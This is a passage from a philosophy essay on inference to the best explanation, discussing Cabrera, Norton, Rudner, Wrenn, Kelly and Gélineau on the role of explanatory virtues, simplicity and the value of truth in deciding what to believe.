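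Cabrera, in *Does IBE Require a ‘Model’ of Explanation?*, also recommends relying on the virtues, but he uses them to define explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether to explain something is to derive it from laws, give its causes or unify it with other facts, and he thinks inference to the best explanation can't depend on any one of these accounts. If every explanation had to contain a law, for example, astronomers could not have inferred Neptune's existence as the best explanation of irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If we accepted all the accounts together, the best causal explanation of the quantum correlations might contradict the best unifying one.

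Cabrera's solution is to give each hypothesis H an overall score r for its virtues, relative to the evidence. Let X be the claim that H counts as an explanation on the correct account, whichever that is. He proposes that

P(H | score r and X) = P(H | score r)

On his view, once we know how virtuous a hypothesis is, learning that it fits the correct account of explanation should not change our confidence in it. For inference, he defines an explanation as any hypothesis whose score reaches some threshold.

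Cabrera goes further than Elliott towards replacing "explanation" with a list. On his definition, the claim about Geller's off night might score too low to be an explanation. Elliott's view of that case seems more plausible, because a hypothesis that is hard to believe may still explain the facts if it is true. Cabrera's score may also depend on an account of explanation. He has to prevent a simple sociological theory from counting as an explanation of why stars collapse into black holes, so he points out that it gives no causal mechanism and unifies nothing relevant. Causal and unifying accounts treat those features as the essence of explanation.

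### Guides that can be wrong

Norton, who complains that the word "values" makes these criteria sound freely chosen, adds that we usually call something a value when we prize it for its own sake. Scientists, he says, want simplicity as a means to the truth, and nobody can choose which means work. For example, reading animal entrails is a poor way to predict the future, and no community could make it a good one by valuing it.

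Some criteria are easy to justify on this view. An inconsistent theory contains at least one falsehood, so anyone who wants the truth has reason to avoid inconsistency. Simplicity is harder to justify, because Norton denies that any general rule of reasoning favors simpler hypotheses. He thinks simplicity stands in for particular background facts, which differ from one subject to another. If he is right, a linking principle about simplicity is a factual claim that holds in some areas and fails in others.

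Norton's criticism of the word "value" is less persuasive. People value seat belts because they save lives, and nobody thinks that a community can choose whether seat belts work. So scientists can value simplicity as a means to an end and still be wrong about whether it serves that end. Norton's main point still holds, but only for someone who accepts truth as the aim.

Values may also enter when we decide how good an explanation has to be before we believe it. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make ethical judgements, because the evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal contaminant than that a harmless product is well made. Norton replies that ethics has no bearing on how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and that scientists who consider the consequences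 are acting as members of society.

This distinction helps someone who wants to rank explanations neutrally, but it doesn't provide a neutral threshold. The driver may be confident enough in theft to call her insurer, but not confident enough to accuse a neighbor.

### Is the aim worth having?

Wrenn compares two pieces of advice. People who want to get the most out of their heroin should take it with friends, and people who want to get the most out of their dinner should eat with friends. Both may be right about how to reach the goal, but getting the most out of heroin is not a goal worth having. Similarly, in explanation, the advice "Prefer simpler hypotheses if you want the truth" is worth following only if truth is worth wanting.

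Quine thought that epistemology raises no question of "ultimate value", only the question of what works. Wrenn answers that Quine's comparison of epistemology with engineering doesn't establish this. Quine's only reason for thinking that epistemology needs nothing more than means and ends seems to be that his own kind of epistemology offers nothing more. As Hookway notes in *Naturalism and Rationality*, nobody seriously doubts that empirical findings help us decide how to form beliefs. The dispute is over whether all the important norms of belief are about means to ends.

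One reply is that the aim needs no defense because we already have it. We want to know who broke the window, which mushrooms are poisonous and when the train leaves, and true beliefs help us get almost everything else we want. Thomas Kelly objects that reasons for belief don't vary with our goals in the way this reply implies. In his example, you would rather not know how a whodunit ends, but when a friend tells you that the butler did it, you still have a reason to believe it. If such reasons came from your goals, you could get rid of this one by not caring about the truth.

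It is hard to accept that everyone has a general goal of believing whatever is true. *The true, the good and the justified* (Gélineau, 2025) gives the example of the 323rd entry in an old telephone book for Wichita, Kansas. Nobody need care what the entry says, and even an immortal being with unlimited time would miss nothing by ignoring it. Yet someone who happens to read it has a reason to believe that it says what it appears to say. Gélineau also rejects the suggestion that such reasons come from the usefulness of truth to a community. On that account, benefits to other people's beliefs could justify one person's false belief, and there would be no good answer to what someone living alone should believe.

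Kelly's objection is a bigger problem for this account of reasons than for a definition of "best" by an aim. Wrenn remarks that hammers make bad airfoils even if nobody ever tries to fly with one. In the same way, theft can be the most probable or the most illuminating explanation of the smashed window whether or not anyone wants truth or understanding. So the definition can withstand Kelly's objection, but it no longer explains why someone without the goal should believe the explanation it selects.

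Another reply is that being subject to a standard of truth is part of what belief is. We can assume or imagine something that we know to be false, but a person who asks whether to believe that there was a thief normally settles it by asking whether there was one. Anyone who has beliefs would then be subject to the standard without having to adopt truth as a goal. This answers Kelly, since the standard applies to unwelcome and trivial beliefs too.

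However, it supports the likeliest explanation, not the loveliest. Someone who believed only what was probable would fully meet the standard, even if they never understood why anything happened. A defender of understanding would have to show that belief, or inquiry, aims at more than truth. As with chess, one can also doubt whether a standard that is part of an activity has any authority outside it.

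The philosophers Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard hold that truth is the fundamental value within the epistemic domain, which leaves open whether it is valuable absolutely. Gélineau finds it hard to see what kind of value a value within a domain could be. Inflicting pain is valuable for its own sake from a sadist's point of view, but taking up that point of view doesn't make it appropriate to value cruelty.

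Gélineau therefore treats "epistemic value" as a placeholder. Our norms of belief forbid wishful thinking and require attention to the evidence because following the evidence is more likely to lead to true beliefs. When philosophers say that true belief has epistemic value, "value" refers only to the role truth plays in explaining these norms. It doesn't imply that truth is good, or that we ought to collect as many truths as possible.

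This proposal is attractive for someone who wants to replace "best", because "epistemically better" would mean something like "more likely to lead to the truth", which contains no evaluative term. However, it explains why our norms have the content they do, but not why anyone should follow them. In Gélineau's full account, the value of truth explains some norms of belief, and others come from the good functioning of the processes by which we form and revise beliefs, regardless of the value of truth. "Good functioning" is itself evaluative, though perhaps only in the sense in which a watch that keeps time is a good watch.
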